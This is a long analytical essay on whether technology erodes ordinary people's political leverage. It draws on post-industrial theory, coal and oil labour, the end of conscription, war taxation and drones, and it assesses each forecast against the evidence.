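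Daniel Bell, the American sociologist who had sat on the automation commission, popularized the term *post-industrial society* for a society where most people work in services and knowledge jobs rather than manufacturing. In *Welcome to the post-industrial society*, Bell (1976) argued that innovation now came mainly from scientific theory. Mills (2024) explains in *The Arrival of Post-Industrial Society* that Bell expected scientists, managers and other professionals to gain influence as a class, and education to replace property as the main social dividing line. But Bell thought politicians would keep the "power to say 'yes' or 'no'", and he expected a populist revolt against the experts.

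A 1973 review in The New York Review of Books objected that Bell had inferred scientists' political power from the fact that they were indispensable. The government could not have built the atomic bomb without scientists, but General Motors could not build cars without workers either. In Bell's own account of the bomb, soldiers and politicians made all the important decisions. The objection is a good one, since Stalin's engineers were also indispensable and had little political power.

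Bell was right that services would grow, and they now employ more than 70 percent of workers in most rich countries, but experts have not come to rule. Wilensky (2003), in *Postindustrialism and postmaterialism*, calls the idea of technocratic dominance "overblown" and notes that experts' roles vary widely between countries.

### Hobsbawm and Gorz on the end of labour's advance

In 1978 the British historian Eric Hobsbawm gave a lecture called "The Forward March of Labour Halted?" Manual workers' share of the British workforce had fallen from about three-quarters in 1911 to just over half in 1976, and Labour's share of the vote had been shrinking since 1951. In Hobsbawm and Rutherford's *The forward march*, an interview more than thirty years later, he said that he had not meant the lecture as a forecast and had not foreseen Margaret Thatcher. He had wanted to warn unions that they were chasing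 separate pay claims, and that strikes in public services might turn people against them.

Strikes the following winter did that, and Thatcher won the election of May 1979. Hobsbawm's lecture proved correct as a forecast. Union membership peaked in 1979 at about 13 million and is now about half that.

ZNetwork's *André Gorz Was the Theorist Who Predicted the Revolt* quotes Gorz, an Austrian-born French writer, on why skilled workers had once imagined running the factories themselves. Their bosses depended on their know-how, so "on the factory floor, power was theirs". Automation had since made this group much smaller. Companies had also spread production over many distant plants, so workers who seized one would control very little.

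In *Farewell to the Working Class*, first published in French in 1980, Gorz (1982) predicted a society with a growing mass of permanently unemployed people, a privileged group with secure jobs, and temporary workers in between. The temporary workers would feel no attachment to their jobs, so they would want to escape work rather than take it over. Gorz hoped they would get shorter hours and eventually a guaranteed income.

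In *Crisis and Utopia*, Granter and Aroles (2023) write that Gorz first claimed that most people already belonged to this insecure group, then reduced the figure to 50 percent in 1989. They think 50 percent is close to modern estimates of non-standard work in Europe, but such estimates usually include permanent part-timers and the self-employed, many of whom are fairly secure. Gorz also expected automation to eliminate most of the temporary jobs soon, but this did not happen. By 2024, about 70 percent of working-age people in the mostly rich countries of the OECD had jobs, roughly the highest share on record.

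He was also only partly right about scattered production. In 1998 about 9,200 strikers at two General Motors plants in Flint stopped nearly all of the company's North American production, because its other factories kept few spare parts. But General Motors could move work elsewhere, and it went on closing factories in Flint.

### Mitchell on coal and oil

Unlike these writers, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell explained exactly how a machine could take away workers' leverage, first in the article *Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) and then in a book of the same name.

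Mitchell starts with how workers mined and moved coal. Large numbers of men dug it underground, where managers could seldom watch them, and trains carried it along fixed lines to docks, steelworks and power stations. A strike by miners or railwaymen could therefore stop much of a country's industry within weeks. Truthout's *How Coal Brought Us Democracy, and Oil Ended It* quotes his figure that American coal miners struck about three times as often as workers in all major industries between 1881 and 1905.

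Mitchell attributes miners' political power to their position in the energy supply, not to greater anger or better ideas than other workers had. In a passage quoted in *Democracy and fossil fuels*, he argues that earlier workers had plenty of demands but lacked "an effective way of forcing the powerful to listen". Miners had one, and they could also use it on behalf of other workers. Mitchell thinks this helped to win the vote and the welfare state.

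Oil needs fewer workers than coal, and most of them work above ground where supervisors can see them. Pumps push it through pipelines, and tankers can change course, so a strike at one port may only divert tankers to another. Progressive Economics Forum's *Technology and Democracy (continued)* (2019) summarizes Mitchell's further claim that the American government encouraged the move from coal to oil after 1945, partly to weaken the coal unions.

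A reader of that summary objected that "You can't run a car on coal" and that power stations kept burning coal. Oil was also cheap and easy to handle, so it would probably have replaced coal in ships, trains and heating whatever governments thought about miners. The claim about motive is the weakest part of Mitchell's argument, but oil could have reduced miners' leverage even if nobody had planned it.

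The historian Victor Seow's *Carbon Technocracy*, which describes the coal mines that Japan ran at Fushun in Manchuria until 1945 and Chinese Communists ran later, raises a more serious difficulty. The Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) notes that Seow mentions 26 major strikes between 1914 and 1930 but finds little sign that coal itself encouraged democracy. Germany had powerful miners' unions until Hitler abolished all independent unions in 1933. So coal seems to have given workers leverage only where the government let them organize.

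Oil also has bottlenecks. Strikes by Iranian oil workers helped bring down the shah. In September 2000 a few thousand British farmers and lorry drivers blockaded refineries and depots over fuel tax. Most petrol stations ran dry within a week, and the government soon froze the tax. A strike at Venezuela's state oil company in 2002–03 nearly halted exports, but President Hugo Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees and stayed in power.

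The British miners' strikes are the closest thing to a test of Mitchell's argument. In 1972 the miners picketed power stations and fuel depots, caused long power cuts, and won a large pay rise. Two years later, during another dispute, the prime minister, Edward Heath, put industry on a three-day week, called an election over who governed Britain, and lost. In 1984 the miners struck against pit closures, and they returned to work a year later having won nothing.

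Mitchell's argument explains part of the difference. Power stations burned far more oil than usual in 1984–85, so there were no power cuts. But Thatcher's government had also stockpiled coal, and it sent thousands of police to deal with pickets. Most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, partly because the union had refused to hold a national ballot. A plan by the Conservative politician Nicholas Ridley, leaked in 1978, had recommended the stockpiles, the oil-burning stations and the police squads. Oil made it easier to beat the miners, but ministers had to prepare for years to use it.

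### Unions, strikes and pay

Union membership has fallen in most rich democracies since 1980, but by very different amounts. These are approximate OECD figures.

| Country | Employees in unions, 1980 | Employees in unions, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 78% | 65% |
| Britain | 52% | 24% |
| Germany | 35% | 16% |
| Canada | 34% | 26% |
| Japan | 31% | 17% |
| United States | 22% | 10% |
| France | 19% | 10% |

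Strikes declined even more. Britain lost almost 13 million working days a year to strikes in the 1970s and about 660,000 a year in the 1990s. In the United States, stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers fell from an average of 289 a year in the 1970s to 15 a year in the 2010s. But fewer strikes do not always mean weaker workers. Swedish unions rarely strike, because employers know the unions could and usually settle first.

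Strikes have partly recovered. Britain lost about five million working days to strikes between June 2022 and the end of 2023, and the United States had 33 large stoppages in 2023 and 31 in 2024. Some were very successful. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a 62 percent pay rise over six years. Workers can now stop a country's trade at container ports as effectively as they once could on coal railways. But strikes remain far below the level of the 1970s, and the share of American workers in unions has stayed at about 10 percent.

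The evidence on pay is more mixed. In 2014, the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that labour's share of corporate income around the world had fallen by about five percentage points since 1975, and attributed about half of the fall to cheaper machines and computers. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton later corrected for differences in how countries count housing and self-employment, and found that the share had fallen in the United States but stayed fairly stable in the other large rich economies. European companies bought the same cheap computers, so technology alone is unlikely to explain the American fall.

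### Workers in parliament and influence over policy

Former manual workers made up about 16 percent of British members of parliament in 1979 and 3 percent in 2015. The political scientist Tom O'Grady found that this decline affected policy, because Labour members who had made their careers in politics supported welfare cuts more readily than colleagues from working-class jobs. In the United States, working-class representation was already low. Nicholas Carnes calculates that for as long as records have been kept, members of Congress have on average spent less than 2 percent of their earlier careers in working-class jobs.

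Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) carried out the best-known study of whose opinions policy follows. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They then compared three possible influences on policy: the opinions of middle-income people, the opinions of the richest tenth, and the positions of powerful interest groups.

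"Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014) found that the opinions of middle-income Americans made almost no difference to government policy after controlling for the opinions of affluent Americans and the positions of interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when only a fifth of affluent people favoured it, and about 45 percent of the time when four-fifths did.

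The main objection to Gilens and Page's claim that ordinary Americans have almost no influence on policy is that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 policy questions in the data. On those, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Gilens and Page can reply that comparing majorities ignores how strongly each group leans one way. Even so, their claim is too strong, because ordinary people often get what they want when richer people want it too.

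Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer used several hundred survey questions to find a similar bias in Germany between 1980 and 2013. Policy followed the opinions of the poorest Germans least, although German parties depend much less on private donors than American ones. Both studies begin around 1980, so neither shows whether policy followed workers' opinions more closely in 1960.

### Working-class voters since 2016

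Workers who can no longer shut down a country's factories by striking may still decide its elections. In Britain's 2016 referendum about 64 percent of manual workers and people out of work voted to leave the European Union, against the advice of most party leaders. Donald Trump won the presidency that year by about 78,000 votes across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and owed his victory largely to white voters without degrees.

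Bell's prediction about education seems to have held up particularly well. Gethin, Martínez-Toledano and Piketty examined elections in 21 Western democracies between 1948 and 2020 and found that less educated voters were more likely than graduates to support left-wing parties in the 1950s and 1960s, but by the 2010s the reverse was true. In Germany's election of February 2025, exit polls suggested that 38 percent of workers voted for the far-right Alternative for Germany and only 12 percent for the Social Democrats.

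Politicians responded to working-class voters. Trump raised tariffs to protect factory jobs, and Joe Biden kept most of them and in 2023 became the first sitting president to join a picket line. Workers have had less success with taxes and benefits. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the budget law Trump signed in July 2025 would cost the poorest tenth of households about $1,200 a year, while households in the middle would gain modestly and the richest tenth would gain about $13,600.

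In France, votes in parliament won a concession on pensions that strikes had not. The unions brought more than a million people onto the streets in a single day in March 2023, by the police's count, but President Emmanuel Macron still raised the pension age from 62 to 64. In late 2025 his government suspended the increase because it needed Socialist votes to survive in parliament.

### How much technology explains

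The technical claim came true, since machines and oil replaced miners and many factory workers. The need claim is only partly true, because employers needed other workers instead, often in places where unions were weak. The leverage claim held up better than in the forecasts of the previous sixty years. It is largely true of industrial workers, though technology was only one cause of their loss of leverage.

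The move from factories to services does not by itself explain the decline of unions, because membership also fell within American manufacturing, from 28 percent of workers in 1983 to about 8 percent in 2024. Canada has similar industries and uses the same machines, and in the early 1960s about 30 percent of workers in each country belonged to unions. Canada's share is still close to that, according to its national statistics agency. American law lets employers campaign hard against a union before workers vote on it and permanently replace many kinds of strikers, while several Canadian provinces restrict both.

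Britain's strike laws changed more abruptly. Between 1980 and 1993, Conservative governments banned strikes in support of other workers and required postal ballots before a strike. Labour kept most of these laws when it returned to power in 1997. Its leaders had decided they could not win with working-class votes alone, so they also courted the middle class.

Trade also did a great deal of damage. Acemoglu, Autor and their colleagues estimate that competition from China eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures imply that industrial robots eliminated roughly 400,000 between 1990 and 2007. Robots are only one kind of automation, and container ships and computers made it easier to move production abroad. Nobody can completely separate the effects of trade from those of technology, but trade also depended on governments agreeing to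 let the goods in.

The prediction was partly right about the outcome. These countries kept their elections and most of their civil liberties, but their governments seem to respond more to affluent people than to others. Governments can still change how much power unions have. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end collective bargaining for about a million federal employees. That December Britain repealed most of the limits on strikes that Conservative governments had added since 2016.

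## 1970s to today: the end of mass conscription as a test

Factory workers lost leverage slowly and for several reasons, so it is hard to say how much technology contributed. Conscription is easier to study because it ended on known dates. Britain called up its last men in 1960, the United States stopped drafting in 1973, and France, Spain, Italy and Germany gave it up between 2001 and 2011. If ordinary people won votes, pensions and taxes on the rich because rulers needed them as soldiers, they should have started to lose these things once rulers stopped needing them.

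### Andreski's ratio

Stanislav Andreski, a Polish-born sociologist who worked in Britain, argued in 1954 that a society is more equal when more of its people take part in war. He called the share who do so the *military participation ratio*:

military participation ratio = people used in war ÷ total population

Revolutionary France had 732,474 soldiers in 1794 and about 27 million people, a ratio of 2.7 percent. A medieval kingdom of two million people that relied on 5,000 knights would have had a ratio of 0.25 percent. Andreski expected the kingdom to be less equal, because a small group of fighters can take what they like from a large population that can't fight.

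He also thought that expensive weapons lower the ratio. *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011) models how this could happen. A warrior has to train and equip his sons, so he needs a higher income than a peasant to raise the same number of children. If equipment becomes more expensive, warriors have fewer children until there are few enough warriors for each to be rich. The model covers only hereditary warriors in farming societies, but it gives Orwell's rule about expensive weapons a mechanism that his article lacked.

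According to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), Andreski believed that as armed forces grow, a society tends to become more hierarchical and to fall under a single authority. He did not think that large armies make people free. North Korea has more than a million soldiers among about 26 million people, one of the highest ratios in the world, and its people have no say in government.

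He also predicted that better transport, and the growing advantage of armies over unarmed people, would make it "fairly easy" to keep down the world's population. He doubted that a democracy such as the United States would stay liberal and democratic if it came to dominate the world. The United States came close to such dominance after 1991, but it kept its elections and could not keep down Iraq or Afghanistan, so his forecast did not come true.

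### The vote as a promise to soldiers

Andreski did not explain why rulers would give soldiers the vote when they could pay them instead. The economists Ticchi and Vindigni offer an answer in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008). In their model, a rich minority governs a country that may have to fight a neighbour. The country wins if enough ordinary citizens fight hard and otherwise loses. After a defeat, the enemy takes a fixed share of everyone's income for ever. Fighting hard is dangerous and exhausting, and officers cannot watch every man, so the rich have to give soldiers a reason to do it.

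Suppose a soldier would fight hard for £100 or more, and the rich promise him a pension worth £150. He should accept if he believes them. But once the war is over, the rich can save £150 by breaking their word. He can foresee this, so he doesn't fight hard. If the rich give soldiers the vote, the soldiers can tax the rich themselves and no longer have to trust them.

Governments seldom change the constitution during a war, so at first they only promise soldiers the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni argue that the rich will keep this promise if another war is likely soon, because soldiers who had been cheated once would not fight hard again. As peace lasts, another war becomes less likely and the rich are more tempted to break a promise of money, but by then the citizens already have the vote.

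In the model, whether the rich extend the vote depends on how much they would lose in a defeat. If they would lose very little, they offer soldiers nothing. If they would lose almost everything, they dare not break a promise of money, so they can pay soldiers and keep power for themselves. They extend the vote only when the possible loss is somewhere in between. Ticchi and Vindigni use the model to explain why Prussia and then Germany built a welfare state without becoming democratic. They say it applies only to mass armies, since a small professional force can be paid in the ordinary way.

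Their evidence is that many countries adopted universal suffrage during or just after a world war, including Austria and Sweden in 1918, Germany and the Netherlands in 1919, and France and Italy in 1946. But Sweden and the Netherlands were neutral in the First World War. Their rulers extended the vote partly because they had just seen a revolution in Germany, and people can threaten a revolution whether or not the army needs them. French men had kept the vote since 1848, more than fifty years before France made conscription universal.

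Some groups have also gained far fewer rights from military service than others. The Israeli scholar Yagil Levy uses the term "convertibility" for a group's ability to turn military service into rights. About 380,000 Black Americans served in the First World War, yet southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting for another 45 years. In Switzerland, opponents of votes for women pointed out that only men served in the army. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971.

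### War and taxes on the rich

Tax rates are a more exact measure of what ordinary people gained from mass war. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) collected top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. Rates stayed low through the nineteenth century and rose steeply during the world wars. According to Hemel's *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of their later book, the average top rate rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920 in countries that mobilized for the First World War, and from 10 to 17 percent in those that did not.

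Governments raised taxes on everybody, but much more on the rich. A British taxpayer with an income of £150 a year paid about 4 percent of it in total tax in 1913 and 9 percent in 1918. For someone with an income of £50,000, the share rose from 8 percent to 51 percent.

Scheve and Stasavage estimate that a war of mass mobilization raised the top tax rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, and find no evidence that extending the vote raised it. In one version of their analysis, though, mobilization raised the rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point elsewhere. The difference is much smaller in another version, but both suggest that people gained more from being needed as soldiers if they could also vote.

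Scheve and Stasavage think the wars changed people's idea of a fair tax by convincing them that a state that conscripted poor men while rich men profited from war contracts owed the poor some compensation. Canada's finance minister rejected an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, unions demanded a "conscription of wealth", and the government introduced an income tax in July.

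Hemel suspects that the fairness arguments mattered less than bargaining power. Governments badly needed young men, and most of them came from ordinary families, so those families could demand more in return. This is the simplest form of the leverage claim, but the dates fit it poorly. Britain's top rate peaked at 60 percent in 1920 and 1921, after most of the soldiers had gone home. Fear of unrest, war debts and promises made during the fighting probably helped keep it high.

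The need for soldiers was not always enough to make governments tax the rich more. Using data from up to 18 countries, Dorr and Shin (2020) found in *War, inequality, and taxation* that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

### Railways and the mass army

The need for huge armies was fairly new. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, assembled figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They compared only the 443 years in which a country was at war, because the size of a peacetime army is a poor guide to how many men a state would use in a fight.

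| Century | Average armed forces in war years | Average mobilization rate | Highest mobilization rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% | 19.0% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% | 16.1% |

The 19 percent figure is for Sweden in 1632, which hired so many foreign soldiers that the figure is a poor measure of how many Swedes served. Otherwise, the average rate hardly changed for three hundred years and then doubled, mostly because of the two world wars.

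Onorato and colleagues attribute the rise of mass armies to railways. Before railways, an army had to take most of its food from the country it marched through, so a very large one would soon have starved. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they had to reach new food. Railways could bring food and shells to millions of men in one place. France first used railways on a large scale in war in 1859, and from then on the share of their population that the great powers mobilized was about two percentage points higher than before. That share showed no clear rise after 1789, which counts against the popular view that the French Revolution's nation in arms created the mass army.

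Onorato and colleagues argue against the idea that countries built railways because they wanted big armies. They say governments expecting war usually took over railways but did not build more track. They also compare Britain's army with its navy, which did not travel by train. Between 1813 and 1917 the army grew by 1,231 percent and the navy by a little over 150 percent.

After 1970 the mobilization rate fell by two percentage points, roughly to its level before railways. Onorato and colleagues link this to cruise missiles and other weapons that can hit distant targets precisely, so that an army needs fewer men near them. By the late 1970s Soviet planners feared that such weapons would wreck their plan to push a mass army across Europe.

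They are rightly much less sure of this half of their argument. Great powers fought few wars after 1970. The link between cruise missiles and smaller forces disappears when the two world wars are left out of the data. Nuclear weapons fit the figures about as well as cruise missiles. Countries with cruise missiles were not clearly more likely to have ended conscription.

The dates suggest that politics did at least as much as technology to end conscription. The United States ended the draft after the Vietnam War had made it deeply unpopular. France, Italy and Germany kept conscription until after the Soviet Union collapsed, although NATO had possessed precision weapons for years. But the fact that governments stopped needing conscripts matters more than the reason when testing whether ordinary people lost political leverage.

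### Before and after conscription

These are approximate figures for six countries. The tax rates leave out some surcharges, and social spending means public spending on pensions, health, benefits and similar programmes as a share of national output.

| Country | Conscription ended | Top income tax rate then | Top rate in 2019 | Social spending then | Social spending in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
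| Britain | 1960 | 89% | 45% | 10% | 20% |
| United States | 1973 | 70% | 37% | 12% | 19% |
| France | 2001 | 53% | 45% | 28% | 31% |
| Spain | 2001 | 48% | 45% | 19% | 25% |
| Italy | 2005 | 43% | 43% | 25% | 28% |
| Germany | 2011 | 45% | 45% | 26% | 26% |

No country in the table took the vote away from the people it no longer conscripted. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was still drafting teenagers, and many supporters said that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. This fits the theory well. But Britain had made the same change in 1969, several years after its last conscripts went home, and neither country has since raised the age.

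Social spending did not fall in any of the six countries, and it roughly doubled in Britain. An ageing population explains much of the increase. Even so, most of the money now goes on pensions and health care, largely for people too old to fight, which would be odd if governments spent it to obtain soldiers.

Top tax rates fit the theory better, since they fell by almost half in Britain and the United States, but these cuts came years after conscription ended. Britain still had a top rate of 83 percent in 1979, and the American rate stayed at 70 percent until 1981. Hemel points out that the United States kept its top rate above 90 percent for more than a decade after the Korean War, then cut it to 70 percent as it was sending more troops to Vietnam. Countries that kept conscription also cut their rates. Austria's fell from 62 to 50 percent in 1989, and Norway's fell from about 75 percent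 in 1980 to under 50. So ending conscription cannot be the main reason for the cuts, although it may have removed one argument against them.

All six countries still hold competitive elections. Freedom House, an American organization, scores countries out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. It lowered the United States' score from 94 in 2010 to 83 in 2020, but that decline began almost forty years after the draft ended. Hungary, which ended conscription in 2004, and Turkey, which kept it, both became much less democratic after 2010.

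Comparisons like these cannot separate the effects of conscription from those of other changes, such as the decline of unions and the end of the Cold War. The American draft lottery of 1969 comes closer to an experiment, because officials drew birthdays at random. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker found that young men whose numbers put them at greater risk of being drafted became more opposed to the war and more likely to vote Democratic. The finding shows how the draft affected men's opinions, but not whether it made the government treat them better.

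As predicted, governments in rich countries needed fewer soldiers from the 1970s until at least 2022. The prediction that people would lose leverage as a result is partly true at best, with some support from evidence on taxes and almost none from evidence on social spending. In most of these countries, government did not become less free, contrary to the prediction.

### Whether rights outlast the need for soldiers

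A supporter of the theory can reply that people keep their rights after the reasons for granting them are gone. In Ticchi and Vindigni's account, rulers extend the vote precisely because they can't easily take it back, so their model predicts that it would survive after 1973. The vote still gives citizens leverage when they no longer have any as soldiers.

Research on welfare states describes how wartime benefits can become permanent. Obinger and Schmitt (2018), in *The legacy of World War II on social spending*, argue that the Second World War created new groups who depended on the state, such as disabled veterans, and changed political institutions in ways that later helped welfare to grow. During the First World War, the German government worked with trade unions to mobilize labour and expanded social assistance. According to *The Impact of War on Welfare State Development in Germany*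 (2018), this prepared the way for later programmes such as the unemployment insurance of 1927.

But rulers may improve soldiers' lives without bargaining with them. Obinger lists military concern about the quantity and quality of the population among the possible causes of welfare in *Conscription, the Military, and Welfare State Development*. When Britain fought the Boers in South Africa around 1900, the army rejected so many volunteers as unfit that politicians began to worry about children's health. In 1906 Parliament allowed councils to provide school meals, even though children were in no position to demand them. A government that expected to fight with machines would have had less reason to feed children.

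The link between war and welfare is still contested, according to Obinger and Petersen's (2017) review of the research, *Mass Warfare and the Welfare State*. The reply that rights can outlast conscription also makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can count any loss of rights after conscription ends as confirmation and explain any rights that survive as merely long-lasting. A fairer test is whether countries that never needed mass armies can become democratic and stay that way.

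Costa Rica and Botswana show that people can have political rights even when their rulers hardly need them as soldiers. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, let women vote the following year, and has been the most stable democracy in Central America since. Botswana has held regular elections since independence in 1966 and had no army until 1977. Both countries are small and have been lucky in their neighbours or allies. Ticchi and Vindigni suggested that democracy had failed to take hold in Latin America because the region had escaped mass war. By the time they wrote, Argentina and Brazil had each been democratic for more than twenty years without a mass war.

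### The return of mass since 2022

Many officers expected machines to reduce the need for soldiers further. *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay published in the Texas National Security Review in 2025, collects several forecasts. In 2014 the American general Robert Cone suggested that robots could replace a quarter of American troops by 2030. In 2017 John Bassett, a British intelligence analyst, predicted that the United States would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. In 2020 Nick Carter, the head of Britain's armed forces, thought that a quarter of British troops could be robots within a decade.

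Bassett's prediction did not come true, and the other two are not yet settled. But governments cut their forces. The United States had 1.28 million people on active duty in 2024, about 0.4 percent of its population, compared with 9 percent in 1945. The British Army shrank by 30 percent after 2000, to about 77,000.

*Ghost in the Machine* argues that these cuts rest on an untested assumption. A country with better machines may win a small war with few soldiers. But if both sides have similar machines and are fighting for survival, each keeps escalating until they need large numbers of people to take and hold ground. Interwar forecasts of small tank armies failed in a similar way. The essay notes that Russia invaded Ukraine with only about 150,000 troops, while the Soviet Union had used four times as many to occupy Czechoslovakia, a much smaller country, in 1968.

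Ukraine's experience supports much of this argument. In January 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said its forces had about 880,000 people. With some 30 million people living in the territory it controlled, Ukraine's mobilization rate was close to 3 percent, slightly higher than that of revolutionary France. It was making millions of drones but still didn't have enough infantry. In April 2024 it had lowered the minimum conscription age for men from 27 to 25.

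Even so, drones do replace some soldiers. By 2025 Ukrainian brigades were holding long stretches of the front with very few infantrymen, because drones could spot and kill most attackers before they arrived. Without drones Ukraine would have needed more men or lost more ground. The essay is more convincing against the idea that a major war needs hardly anyone than against the idea that machines can reduce the number of soldiers needed.

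The Ukrainian state's need for its people has given them some leverage, though individual soldiers have little of it. Parliament dropped a plan to let conscripts go home after three years because the army could not spare them, and martial law has ruled out elections. Men have used what leverage they have by leaving the army or refusing to join it. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said about 200,000 soldiers were absent without permission and two million men were wanted for avoiding the draft. Civilians have had more success acting together. In July 2025 crowds protested against a law that weakened anti-corruption agencies, and the government reversed it within ten days, though European governments had also objected.

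Russia recruited soldiers without offering them rights. When Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 men in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of others fled the country. He then relied mostly on volunteers, and by 2024 some regions were offering signing bonuses worth several years' local wages. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, rulers give up power because soldiers don't trust them to pay later, a problem Putin avoided by paying much of the money in advance.

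The war in Ukraine is also a new test of Scheve and Stasavage's theory. In their 2016 book, excerpted as *Taxing the rich by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage*, they predicted that drones and precision weapons made it unlikely that the rich would again be taxed as heavily as they were in the twentieth century. Ukraine has mobilized more than 2 percent of its population, the threshold Juliana Londoño Vélez uses to define a war of mass mobilization in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). Yet Ukraine kept its flat income tax and in December 2024 raised a flat military levy from 1.5 to 5 percent for most civilians. Foreign aid may have spared it from taxing the rich more. Russia, which is far less democratic and has mobilized a smaller share of its population, introduced higher rates for higher earners in 2025, although its new top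 rate was only 22 percent.

Other European countries have begun to restore compulsory service. Lithuania did so in 2015, after Russia seized Crimea, followed by Sweden in 2017 and Latvia in 2024. Croatia's parliament voted in October 2025 to bring back two months of compulsory training, and Denmark extended its draft to women that year. These drafts fall short of mass conscription. Sweden, for example, trains fewer than one in ten of its 18-year-olds and chooses them partly for their motivation. Germany passed a law in December 2025 that requires young men to answer a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, but the government needs another vote in parliament before it can conscript anyone. The government decided to try paying volunteers about €2,600 a month first.

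## 2001 to today: drones and public restraint on war

After the draft ended in 1973, most Americans no longer had to fear that they or their sons would be drafted to fight in a war. In October 2001, an American drone fired a missile in combat for the first time, in Afghanistan. The government could now kill enemies abroad without risking the shooter's life. Critics predicted that presidents would start more wars because voters would have little reason to object.

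### Kant's argument

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that citizens will be very cautious about war if the government needs their consent, because they would have to fight, pay for the war, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who doesn't need their consent can go to war as if to a "pleasure party", because he gives up none of his banquets or hunting.

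Kant saw that governments could hide some of the costs of war by borrowing. Britain had learned to borrow enough to fight a war before raising the taxes to pay for it. Kant wanted states to stop borrowing for war because credit made wars too easy to wage.

Andreski and others thought soldiers had leverage because rulers needed them to fight. In Kant's argument, citizens already have a say in whether to go to war, and the burdens of war give them a reason to oppose it. A weapon that spares soldiers may therefore make voters less interested in stopping a war, though they remain just as able to stop it.

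### The forecast for drones

P. W. Singer, an American political scientist, applied this argument to military robots. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) quotes him pointing out that the United States already had no draft, no war taxes and no formal declarations of war. If only machines were at risk, he argued, a leader "doesn't even need to unite the country behind the effort". Walsh also quotes his remark that politicians could now avoid "the political consequences of the condolence letter".

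The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps called this a moral hazard, a term from insurance. A driver with full insurance may drive less carefully because someone else will pay for a crash. Kaag and Kreps argued that Americans would likewise be more careless about war if nearly all the dead were foreigners. They expected presidents to rely increasingly on drones, which would let them look strong without losing American soldiers. Voters' wish to protect soldiers would therefore lead to safer ways of fighting rather than to peace, and leaders might no longer need popular permission to fight.

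Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun thought drones would make small wars more likely and major wars less likely, because a drone strike is less likely to escalate than a clash between soldiers. Zach Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu agreed that drones would make it easier to use force but thought this could be good, because governments often refuse to risk their soldiers to stop a massacre abroad.

Some writers wanted to bring back the draft. *Universal Conscription as Technology Policy*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argued that new weapons were lowering the political barriers to war and that a draft would raise them again by giving every family a stake in the decision. It also argued that the military needed computer experts who would never volunteer. Charles Rangel, a Democratic congressman and Korean War veteran, had proposed a draft in 2003. He later said that the government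 would never have invaded Iraq if its members had expected young people from their own communities to go. The House rejected his bill 402 to 2 in 2004, and Rangel himself voted against it.

The draft is still unpopular. An Overton Insights survey of May 2026, reported on Antiwar.com in *Poll* (2026), found that Republicans, Democrats and independents all opposed a draft. A draft would do less to restrain leaders if machines did most of the fighting, because parents would have less to fear if their children were operating drones from Nevada.

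A more recent version of the forecast concerns weapons that need no pilot. In *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), US Army Major Bradley Craycraft argues that kings gave ordinary people rights because they needed mass armies, and that swarms of autonomous weapons will cut the public out of war again. He admits that drone strikes and the volunteer army had already partly done this.

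### Deaths, taxes and the draft

The American public can react to three main burdens of a war: soldiers' deaths, higher taxes and the draft. Drones mostly affect the first. A pilot thousands of miles away cannot die if the enemy shoots down the aircraft. But pilots were already fairly safe against weak enemies. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo without losing anyone in combat. The House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on whether to support the air campaign, and President Clinton continued it.

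Drones are cheaper than most crewed warplanes, so they also reduce the financial cost of war. But the American government had already stopped asking taxpayers to pay for wars as it fought them. Truman raised taxes to pay for the Korean War, while George W. Bush cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 and borrowed the money for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, as Kant had feared governments would.

The US draft had ended a generation before the first drone strike. Drones may help prevent its return by reducing the number of recruits the armed forces need.

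### Whether drones raise support for force

In early 2015, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested the forecast by randomly assigning more than 3,000 Americans, recruited online, to read one of twelve invented news stories about a planned attack. In each story, the attack used drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops and had one of four aims, such as killing terrorists or stopping a massacre.

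Walsh and Schulzke found that people supported drone strikes more than ground attacks whatever the aim, but the difference was small, about as large as the difference in support between men and women. It might matter if the country were evenly divided about a war, but it would not make an unpopular war popular. When the aim was to stop a massacre, people slightly preferred crewed aircraft to drones, which gives little reason to think that drones will make the public much keener on humanitarian wars.

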